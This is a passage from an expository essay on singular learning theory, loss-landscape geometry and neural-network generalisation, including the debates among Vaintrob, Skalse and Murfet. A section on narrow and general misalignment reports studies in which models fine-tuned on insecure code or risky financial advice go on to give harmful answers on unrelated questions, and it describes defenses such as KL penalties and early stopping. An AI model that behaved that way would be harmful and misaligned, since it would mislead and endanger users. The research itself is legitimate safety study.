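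The individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Part of the disagreement arises because these models are weak and often guess, and two models' guesses usually differ.

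Larger language models seem to behave more alike across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

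*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three 3-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. The same models differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar benchmark. Three seeds are too few to reveal a rare outlier.

An average can also hide a split between success and failure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters. Models in one could add the longer numbers, while models in the other mostly could not.

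Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model. In each of 80 runs, they reset its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU knowledge test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of runs scored close to 0% on MMLU and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format, so their scores do not show that they lacked knowledge. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around or above 25%. The 0.5B runs may also have had different training losses, so the split shows how much the random seed can matter, but not whether minima with the same loss behave differently.

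### Same predictions, different features

Networks can differ even when their predictions are nearly identical. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained transformers to fill in missing words in text generated by a random grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss, 3.196. They could also generate unlimited text, so the networks could not memorise a training set.

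One experiment compared two transformers with 235 million parameters each. One was trained normally, and the other had an additional objective designed to make its internal features less useful for later tasks without changing its loss. They reached losses of 3.204 and 3.206, both within about 0.01 of the minimum, so both predicted missing words with nearly the correct probabilities.

Liu, Xie and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on their internal features to identify parts of the sentence structure. The classifier was 89.9% accurate with the normal network and 83.1% with the altered one. On a harder version of the task, its accuracy was 49.2% and 42.3%, respectively. With a lookup table that outputs exactly the right probabilities, and so has the minimum loss, its accuracy was only 71.2% on the first task and 39.7% on the harder one.

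The test sentences came from the same distribution as the training text, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the gap of about 7 points. The networks made almost the same predictions but provided different features for later training. The differences were smaller without the additional objective. Continuing normal training after the loss had levelled off raised accuracy on later tasks by 1.6 points in one setting and 4.0 in another. These experiments used simplified text because it is hard to get close to the lowest possible loss on real text.

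### Narrow and general misalignment

Alignment researchers have produced two specific solutions and compared them directly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data do not require it, because a model could write insecure code and otherwise behave normally. A model can therefore fit harmful data from one domain with a narrow solution, misbehaving only in that domain, or with a general one, misbehaving widely.

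Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) produced the general solution by ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the harmful domain, based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The general solution achieved a lower training loss for a weight change of a given size (its parameter norm), and its loss rose less when they perturbed the weights. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that a little further training without the penalty made the narrow solution's misalignment general again.

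The two solutions therefore don't have exactly the same training loss, and the narrow one may not be a minimum of the original loss at all. They still show how differently two models fit to the same harmful examples can behave on other questions. Kaczér and colleagues also produced narrow misalignment by mixing in safe examples on which deliberately misaligned models had much higher loss than the aligned one. This largely prevented general misalignment but still allowed the narrow kind. A KL penalty on the harmful examples prevented both.

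Researchers still disagree about how reliably ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that broad misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, and that stopping early can prevent it while preserving performance on the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

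In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Without changing the data or adding a penalty, they looked for a run with clearly less broad misalignment than another at equal or lower training loss, but found none. They could not tell whether all the runs had reached the same minimum or different minima that all produce broad misalignment.

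## What does an expansion around one minimum tell us?

The shape of the loss around a minimum determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to that region. Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(θ), a probability distribution over parameter settings that does not depend on the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each θ by the probability of the training data under the network with those parameters, then rescales the product to total 1, giving the posterior. If the loss L is the average negative log probability of the correct outputs, n training examples have probability e^(−nL(θ)). Half the squared error is such a loss, up to a constant, when the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance 1.

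The weight of a region R before rescaling, and the free energy of that region, are

Z(R) = ∫ e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ, with the integral taken over R

F(R) = −log Z(R)

All logarithms here are natural, so a region whose free energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. To compare two minima, we need the integral around each, which a local expansion helps us estimate.

### The Laplace approximation

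Take an isolated minimum θ* of a network with d parameters, and let u be the displacement from it. The gradient at θ* is zero, so to second order

L(θ* + u) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ uᵀHu

where H is the Hessian. Along its eigenvectors, the second term splits into a sum of ½hᵢuᵢ², with one curvature hᵢ for each direction. The integral then splits into a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals:

∫ e^(−nhᵢuᵢ²/2) duᵢ = √(2π/(nhᵢ))

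Multiplying all d of them gives (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of det H, the product of the curvatures. The prior barely changes over such a small region, so its value at θ* is enough. Taking minus the logarithm gives the Laplace approximation:

F ≈ nL(θ*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(θ*)

The first term increases the weight of minima that fit the data well. The second is a penalty of ½ log n per parameter, because each Gaussian narrows in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulate. The third increases the weight of flat minima. For example, if two minima of a one-parameter model have the same loss and prior density but curvatures of 1 and 100, the flatter one has ten times the posterior weight for any n.

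The approximation fails if the curvature is zero in any direction. Every minimum of the two-weight network has a flat direction, so det H is zero, log det H is minus infinity, and the formula gives the neighbourhood infinite weight. The true weight cannot exceed 1, because the loss is never negative and the prior integrates to 1. The error comes from using a Gaussian integral in the flat direction, where the loss does not rise and the integrand does not narrow as n grows.

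Large networks almost always have this problem, because their minima also form continuous sets. If the set is smooth, we can repair the formula simply by using Gaussians only in the curved directions and integrating along the set separately. The penalty is then ½ log n for each curved direction. Smith and Le (2018) therefore argued that degeneracy was not a major limitation of the Laplace formula. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, reply that this is true only of a very benign kind of degeneracy. For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the repaired formula gives no penalty. But the integral of e^(−nw⁴) still shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) as n grows.

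### Measuring volume

Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, replaced the curvatures with a volume. Choose a tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. The theory uses the population loss here, which is the average over all possible data rather than over one training set. For a broad class of models, Watanabe proved that as ε approaches zero,

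V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. Lau and colleagues call λ the local learning coefficient when the volume is measured around one particular minimum, and they call m the local multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more parameters remain within a small tolerance.

The following examples show how the exponent can differ from d/2, the value for a minimum with curvature in every direction:

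| Excess loss | Volume below ε | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ½(xy − 1)², near a point on the curve | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| ½x²y², near the origin | roughly proportional to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

If the loss is w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. If the loss is w⁴, the limits are ±∜ε. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter.

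For the curve xy = 1, the excess loss is below ε when xy differs from 1 by less than √(2ε). Near a point (x, y) on the curve, the parameters that satisfy this form a strip of width 2√(2ε)/√(x² + y²). As ε shrinks, the strip's length stays fixed and its width shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is ½. Every point on the curve has the same λ, including the very sharp (10, 0.1). Sharpness affects only the constant c. The strip is about seven times wider at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1).

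Likewise, when minima form a smooth set and the loss has nonzero curvature in every direction perpendicular to it, λ is half the number of those directions. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 parameters and 50,000 constraints, the volume around the training minima has exponent 25,000. Halving the parameter count instead would give 500,000.

For the crossing xy = 0, let s = √(2ε) and consider the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The region where |xy| < s is a cross with four arms that become thinner away from the origin. Its area is

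4s(1 + log(1/s))

The factor s gives λ = ½, and the logarithm gives m = 2. When ε falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², s becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the factor in brackets nearly doubles, from 7.6 to 14.5. The volume of nearly optimal parameters is therefore larger around a crossing than around a smooth piece of either axis, although λ is the same.

In general, if the excess loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, a coordinate raised to the power 2k has the exponent 1/(2k). The smallest exponent is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For x²y², both exponents are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

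Other losses first need new coordinates. For example, x² + y² is not a product, but substituting x = r and y = rt turns it into r²(1 + t²). This substitution scales areas by |r|, which raises the exponent for r from ½ to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected for a bowl with two curved directions. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry, guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss.

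Those coordinates are hard to find in practice. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. Exact values are generally unavailable for large nonlinear networks.

### The free energy formula

The volume law leads directly to the free energy. Group parameters by their excess loss ε, and suppose first that m = 1 and the prior is constant. The integral of e^(−nε) over the neighbourhood is then

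∫ e^(−nε) cλε^(λ−1) dε ≈ cΓ(λ + 1) n^(−λ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Minus its logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. Roughly speaking, the posterior weight comes from parameters with excess loss up to about 1/n, and their volume is V(1/n).

Watanabe proved that the same exponent appears when a random training set of n examples replaces the average over all data. With the multiplicity included, the local free energy formula is

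F = nL(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

Here L is the training loss, and "bounded" means that the remaining terms do not keep growing with n. The global version applies to the whole parameter space, and its λ is the smallest local learning coefficient among the global minima, because the region whose volume shrinks most slowly eventually dominates.

According to Lau and colleagues, the local version requires that θ* be a local minimum of the population loss and that no nearby minimum with equal loss have a smaller λ. It also requires a limit on how much the log probabilities vary from example to example. This last condition holds automatically when some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but they write that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

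A small λ also need not mean a simple function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = ½. If f₂ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 0, where the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The model therefore has more volume near the lookup table than near the identity.

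### When does the better fit win?

The formula can be used to compare regions that fit the data differently. Suppose region A has training loss 0.01 and λ = 10, while region B has loss 0 and λ = 50, and these losses stay the same as data accumulate. If both multiplicities are 1 and we ignore the bounded terms,

F(A) = 0.01n + 10 log n

F(B) = 50 log n

Region A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n < 40 log n. The two sides meet at n ≈ 42,600.

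| Examples n | F(A) | F(B) | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 | A |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 | A |
| 40,000 | 506 | 530 | A |
| 45,000 | 557 | 536 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 | B |

With 10,000 examples, the posterior strongly favours region A despite its worse fit, because many more parameter settings in A than in B are nearly as good as the best one in their region. The preference switches abruptly between 40,000 examples, where the odds are about 23 billion to one for A, and 45,000, where they are about 2 billion to one for B.

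The exact crossover depends on the terms that we ignored. If a λ of 50 comes from 100 curved directions, making each direction ten times as sharp would leave λ unchanged but add ½ × 100 × log 10 ≈ 115 to F(B), moving the crossover to about 55,200 examples. The formula guarantees that the better fit eventually wins, but the bounded terms can matter a great deal for a dataset of fixed size.

These probabilities apply to a learner that samples from the posterior, and n is the number of examples, not training steps. SGD may not follow the same probabilities. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use the competition between loss and λ as an idealised model of sudden changes during training, and test its predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way.

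### Estimating λ near a trained network

Since nobody can calculate λ for a typical trained network, Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the parameters wander around the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw parameters from a version of the posterior that stays close to θ*, with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

The number β is an inverse temperature, so a smaller β lets the parameters move to places with higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe showed that at this temperature the average of nL matches the leading terms of the free energy. The second term pulls the parameters back towards θ*, with a strength that depends on γ.

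To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method from Welling and Teh (2011) that adds random noise to gradient steps. The procedure is:

1. Start at the trained parameters θ* and compute their training loss.
2. Choose a random batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its average loss at the current θ.
3. Change θ by −(τ/2)[nβg + γ(θ − θ*)], where τ is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance τ to each parameter.
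4. Repeat for thousands of steps and record the loss at each. Discard the early part of the run, before the loss has levelled off.
5. Subtract the loss at θ* from the average of the remaining losses, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The result is

λ̂ = nβ(average sampled loss − L(θ*))

The volume law explains why this works. If V(ε) = cε^λ and the pull towards θ* is weak, the excess loss ε of a sample has density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so a coefficient of 50 corresponds to an average excess loss of 0.0007.

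Estimates of λ can converge slowly when m is greater than 1. For the crossing with loss ½x²y² and both weights between −1 and 1, λ is exactly 0.5, but even perfect sampling gives an estimate of about 0.40 when nβ is 10,000 and about 0.45 when it is 100 million.

The sampler adds its own errors. Lau and colleagues report that steps that are too small, or runs that are too short, cause underestimates because the parameters have not spread out enough. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors and overestimates, and sometimes make the run diverge. If γ is too large, the pull towards θ* overwhelms the gradient of the loss. The estimate can be negative if the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than θ*.

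### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi (2024) had derived an exact formula for their λ. For the two-weight network, that formula gives ½ for both xy = 1 and xy = 0, which agrees with the areas above.

They generated 545 random networks in six size groups, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and created training data from each network's outputs. They ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10% of the samples. The estimates closely followed the exact values at every scale, whether the sampler started from the parameters that generated the data or from parameters found by SGD.

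This test has two gaps. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the smallest value among all the global minima, whereas Lau and colleagues sampled around one randomly chosen minimum. They do not expect the values to differ much in these networks, but they have not proved it. They also only conjecture that replacing a sharply bounded neighbourhood with a gradual pull towards θ* leaves the coefficient unchanged.

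*From Global to Local* (2025) partly fills the first gap by computing exact local coefficients for deep linear networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. The calculation becomes infeasible for larger networks at typical parameter settings. In its experiments, samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter estimated the coefficient better than plain SGLD.

Lau and colleagues then applied the method to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the true value of λ is unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. The estimates can therefore distinguish between networks with almost the same training loss, but this experiment doesn't show that they equal λ.

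### What do the estimates measure?

Estimates for the same network can vary with the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) changed only those settings in one experiment and found that the estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of γ. It concludes that exact comparisons with theory are difficult, and that estimates for different networks are comparable only if γ and the step size are the same.

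A deeper objection is that an estimate of λ at a realistic n may be far from the limiting value that defines λ. If the excess loss is w⁴, λ is ¼. Adding 0.0001w² doubles λ to ½, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But where the excess loss is well above 10⁻⁸, the new loss is almost indistinguishable from w⁴. Even perfect sampling would therefore give an estimate of about 0.25 when nβ is 10,000, and would approach 0.5 only when nβ is far above 100 million. The added term would have almost no effect on any measurement we could make with an ordinary dataset.

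In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that real networks are in this situation. His example is a network with one input, one output, 128 tanh units and no biases, so it has 256 weights. The inputs come from a normal distribution and the target is always zero. Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The loss is then a sum of squared coefficients, one for each polynomial, or mode.

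These squared coefficients shrink very quickly for higher modes. With n examples, a mode that contributes much less than 1/n to the loss has almost no effect on the posterior, so the estimate is at most about half the number of modes above that threshold. Vaintrob predicted that the estimate would grow with the square of log n until it reached the true λ. The results of a sampling experiment matched this prediction, although he warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

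*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks of this kind. The bound is exact with one input and one output, and for 128 hidden units it is 260/46, or about 5.65. Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64, which is much too high, and concluded that reaching it would require an astronomical amount of data. The value of 64 comes from setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero. There is more volume where the incoming weights are also fairly small, because tanh is then so close to a short polynomial that the outgoing weights need to satisfy only about a dozen constraints.

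Vaintrob has accepted the correction and maintains that the basic problem remains, but the correction makes his example much weaker. If the estimate grows with the square of log n, reaching 5.65 requires only √(5.65/64) ≈ 0.3 times the log n that reaching 64 does. For instance, if 64 took 10³⁰ examples, 5.65 would take about 10⁹. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² shows that the general point about finite data does not depend on these numbers.

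Vaintrob accepts that the estimates usefully measure the size of a low-loss region at a given tolerance, and that this size governs how well a Bayesian learner generalises. He objects to treating an estimate as the exponent of a singularity, except for models with very few parameters and for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic models. The tests on deep linear networks therefore do little to answer his objection, since he expects the geometric interpretation to work best for linear networks.

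Chen and Murfet (2025), cited in a reply to Vaintrob, also find in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that the estimates have limited resolution. They study models that predict sequences of tokens, and break the data distribution into modes, which are patterns such as one token often following another. Removing the weakest modes leaves a simplified distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimates for the full and simplified distributions differ by no more than a fixed bound. Increasing β raises the resolution by making the estimate sensitive to weaker modes.

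The theory requires a model to be at a local minimum of its population loss. A trained language model probably is not, yet the estimates often look stable. Chen and Murfet's result suggests that this may be because the model is at or near a minimum of the loss for the simplified distribution, which contains only the patterns that it has learned. They say that this explanation does not completely resolve the problem.

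Vaintrob finds the paper interesting but does not think it answers his objection. Chen and Murfet simplify the data and still interpret the estimate as the geometry of a loss. In Vaintrob's example, the target is zero, so the data has no weak patterns to remove. The modes that matter there belong to the functions the network can compute.

It is also uncertain whether the theorem's conditions hold for large models. One condition limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. For the settings that Chen and Murfet used on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, this roughly requires a sharpness below 30 wherever the sampler goes. They found no measurements for large transformers, and the only figure they cite for comparison is 150, from a small trained ResNet.

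## Why does that expansion not say which minimum training finds?

The free energy formula ranks regions of parameter space by their posterior weight when there is a lot of data. To predict which function training returns, we need four more things to be true:

1. The terms that the formula leaves out are small compared with those it keeps.
2. The region around one point contains most of the parameters that compute a given function.
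3. The regions that the formula favours contain functions that generalise, meaning that they also do well on new data.
4. Training reaches each region about as often as the posterior predicts.

Watanabe's theorems guarantee the first only in the limit of unlimited data, and they do not guarantee the other three at all.

### Terms that stay constant as the data grow

Take two regions that both fit the data exactly, each with multiplicity 1. Region A has a λ that is lower by 2, but its bounded terms are higher by 30. The difference in free energy is

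F(A) − F(B) = 30 − 2 log n

A has the lower free energy only when log n exceeds 15, which takes more than e¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, B is still about 4,300 times as probable.

Making each of 100 curved directions in A 1.8 times as sharp is enough to produce a difference of 30. A normal prior with standard deviation 0.1 adds 50 times the sum of the squared weights, so raising that sum by 0.6 also adds 30.

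The bounded terms also include the total prior weight of a region, which is easy to confuse with λ. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) wrote that, very loosely, regions with low λ have a larger volume. Daniel Murfet, who coauthored the paper on modes of sequence models, replied in the comments that a region's volume affects only the constant term. He interprets λ as how hard it is to make a nearly correct parameter setting slightly more correct.

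The volume law gives the number of bits needed. Since V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, halving the tolerance ε leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume, and it takes λ bits to specify a part that small. Going from a tolerance of 1 to a tolerance of 1/n takes log₂ n halvings, and therefore λ log₂ n bits. This is the λ log n term of the free energy formula in different units. In the example, A needs two fewer bits than B for each halving, but it needs 30 natural units, or 43 bits, more at the start. The totals are equal after about 21.6 halvings, which again gives n ≈ 3.3 million.

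### One function in many places

A local free energy describes one region, but the posterior probability of a function is the total over every region where the network computes that function. Reordered copies of a solution rarely affect the comparison, because most competing functions have equally many copies. But a large network can also compute the same function in ways that are not related by symmetry.

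In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, where SLT stands for singular learning theory, Vaintrob gives the example of modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. He cites an analysis from mean-field theory, one of the infinite-width theories, in which a Bayesian learner in effect draws each hidden unit's incoming weights at random from a fixed distribution. Averaging over many units then gives nearly the right answer. Two networks drawn this way compute almost the same function, but if the distribution has mean zero, the distance between their weight vectors is about √2 times the length of either vector, so a small ball around one contains almost none of the other networks drawn this way.

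According to Vaintrob, each unit here contributes a fixed amount to the free energy to leading order, and no region around a singularity determines the total. The fixed amount is an integral over the distribution of weights. It need not be a rational number, whereas the λ in Watanabe's formula always is.

Conversely, several functions can share the posterior weight. The comment *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* (RLCT, or real log canonical threshold, is the older name for λ) notes that the standard theory doesn't identify which parameters belong to the same hypothesis. It treats all parameter settings that keep posterior weight after training as one hypothesis, even though some may behave very differently on inputs outside the training data.

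Even when all the minima compute the same function, the posterior can concentrate very slowly near the most degenerate point. In the earlier crossing example, the loss is ½x²y² and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The square where both weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 makes up 1% of the area. It contains 39% of the parameters with loss below 10⁻⁶ and 68% of those with loss below 10⁻¹². The share reaches 99% only when the loss cutoff shrinks to about 10⁻³⁹⁹.

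Skalse points out that this concentration also depends on the loss being analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. If the loss is min(|x|, |y|), the minima form the same cross, but the small square never contains more than a tenth of the nearly optimal parameters, however small the tolerance. The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic either. Skalse does not consider this a serious problem by itself, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but thinks it may become one when combined with the limit of infinite data.

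*My impression of singular learning theory* questions whether it matters exactly which point training reaches. It proposes measuring a function's complexity by counting the parameter settings that compute it at the finite precision of a computer. The minima that form the crossing all compute the zero function, so knowing which one a learner prefers gives no information about generalisation. One commenter replied that the preference could matter if training stops early, because settings near the crossing compute functions closer to zero than settings equally far from other minima.

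### Do the leading terms dominate in large networks?

The bounded terms can grow with the size of the network. Suppose two functions differ by 100 in λ, but by only 0.01 per parameter in the bounded terms. In a network with a million parameters, the bounded terms differ by 10,000, so the difference in the λ term outweighs them only when n exceeds e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ examples. We don't yet know whether real networks are anything like this.

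In 2023, Vaintrob thought that realistic datasets were large enough to reveal approximate singularities. In his later essay, he argues that the expansion around a singularity fails for realistic networks, for two reasons. In high dimensions, the approximation's error can be enormous unless n is exponentially large. The theory also needs an exact singularity, which almost any small imperfection in the network or the data removes. He concedes that such worst-case arguments are weak on their own, because approximations often work much better in practice than in the worst case.

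In Vaintrob's second, more specific example, a learner has to write a matrix W as the product of two trainable matrices. The Bayesian answer depends only on the singular values of W, which measure the strengths of its independent components. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction when some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. He writes that in trained networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5.

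Such a sequence has no natural cutoff. With α = 0.4 and a first value of 1, the 100th value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. Approximating it by a singular model with 100 components means treating the 100th value as large and the 101st as zero. Vaintrob reports that no cutoff gives even the right growth of the free energy with n, though he leaves out most of the calculation. He still admires much of the experimental work called singular learning theory, because its measurements do not depend on the expansion being accurate.

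The same dispute resumed in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), after a reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why SGD generalises in overparameterised networks. A defender of the theory, apparently Murfet, answered that it had not, but that it had shown that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalise poorly. The defender added that knowing this would have saved theorists years of confusion.

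A critic who works with Vaintrob went further, arguing that the theory takes the number of examples, n, to infinity with the network fixed, which is the opposite of overparameterisation, while generalisation means guessing correctly from limited data. The defender disputed this description, saying that most of the theory's mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and its average over all data, and that applied mathematicians routinely use asymptotic expansions at finite n. The defender accepted that lower-order terms could be larger than the leading ones at any given n, and said that only experiments could settle when the expansion is valid. In 2023 Murfet had already reported that the formula worked surprisingly well at fairly low n in a small model, and said that whether it would be useful for large language models was an open question.

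The critic then made a testable guess that Bayesian networks usually start to generalise correctly at a much smaller n than the one where the leading terms dominate. The critic held this guess strongly for infinitely wide networks, fairly strongly for mildly overparameterised ones and only weakly for most other reasonable cases. If it is right, simple functions already have more posterior weight than complex ones before λ log n has much influence, and something else explains generalisation. The critic agreed that the argument was not definitive and said they had not investigated the question rigorously.

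The critic also described a form of Bayesian learning in which λ plays no part. Suppose the learner accepts all parameter settings whose outputs are all within some fixed distance of the training labels, and no others. The accepted settings fill regions with the full dimension of parameter space, and the loss is constant inside them. The volume of nearly optimal parameters therefore does not shrink with the tolerance, so λ is zero at every interior point. The regions for different functions differ only in size, which appears in the bounded terms of the free energy formula.

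### A polynomial model that prefers the wrong function

Now suppose that the posterior really does favour degenerate regions. Skalse's main argument is that this can favour bad functions just as easily as good ones. The example is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The learner can represent every polynomial of degree up to four, and it satisfies the assumptions of singular learning theory. It is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit this example exactly, as do infinitely many others. Skalse takes the constant function 1 to be the best guess because it is the simplest, but the learner is biased toward x⁴.

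The reason is that a product of many numbers is small whenever a few of its factors are. If each parameter comes from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the coefficients are close to zero with these probabilities:

| Term | Factors in its coefficient | Chance that the coefficient is within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 1.0% |
| x³ | 2 | 5.6% |
| x² | 3 | 16.2% |
| x | 4 | 32.5% |
| Constant | 5 | 51.2% |

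The model computes x⁴ only when the last four coefficients are near zero, which happens easily. It computes the constant function only when the x⁴ coefficient is near zero, which is rare, and a product of five factors is near 1.

The constant function has the same λ as x⁴, although Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest. If x⁴ is the true function and the inputs vary, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, for a total of 5/2. The total is also 5/2 if the constant function is true. The two differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the volume of nearly correct parameters is larger for x⁴ by a factor that grows like (log 1/ε)⁴. On the single training example, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients, and every exact fit has λ = ½ and multiplicity 1. Skalse's conclusion still holds, but the preference comes from lower-order terms.

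Skalse originally posted the formula with the products in the opposite order, so that the constant term had one factor and the x⁴ term had five. A commenter noticed that this version favours the constant function, and Skalse corrected the order. Both versions can represent the same polynomials and fit the same data, but they have opposite biases because their parameter-function maps (the rules that assign a function to each parameter setting) differ.

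Skalse concludes from this that singular learning theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise, because it abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map, and a Bayesian learner's preferences depend on both.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. It also cites Watanabe's result that the expected error of Bayesian prediction is approximately λ/n for large n. For Skalse's model, that gives about 0.0025 with 1,000 examples, whether the truth is x⁴ or the constant function, so the model would learn either one well from that much data. But Skalse is asking what the model predicts after one example, where λ/n is not accurate. Foré suggests that deep learning researchers want to know something the theory does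 not currently provide.

Vaintrob replied in 2023 that complexity in this theory is relative to a loss landscape. He compared this to light, which follows a locally fastest route through a material even when that route isn't the simplest. He also saw no reason to expect Skalse's model to learn the simplest polynomial, at least without weight decay. Skalse agreed that the model was unlikely to learn it, and said that this was his point, because a learner that generalises well should learn it.

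### How large models can generalise, and why neural networks do

Murfet separates two questions that people often merge. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, when the classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter suggests it should not. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people actually use. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, apart from open problems such as whether the large-n limit is appropriate and how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained with SGD. It does not answer the second, which would require some fact specific to neural networks.

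He does claim that the theory makes the second question more precise. For a learner that predicts with parameters drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss in the region and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another number that depends on the model and the data. The puzzle then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Murfet says he knows little about the answer.

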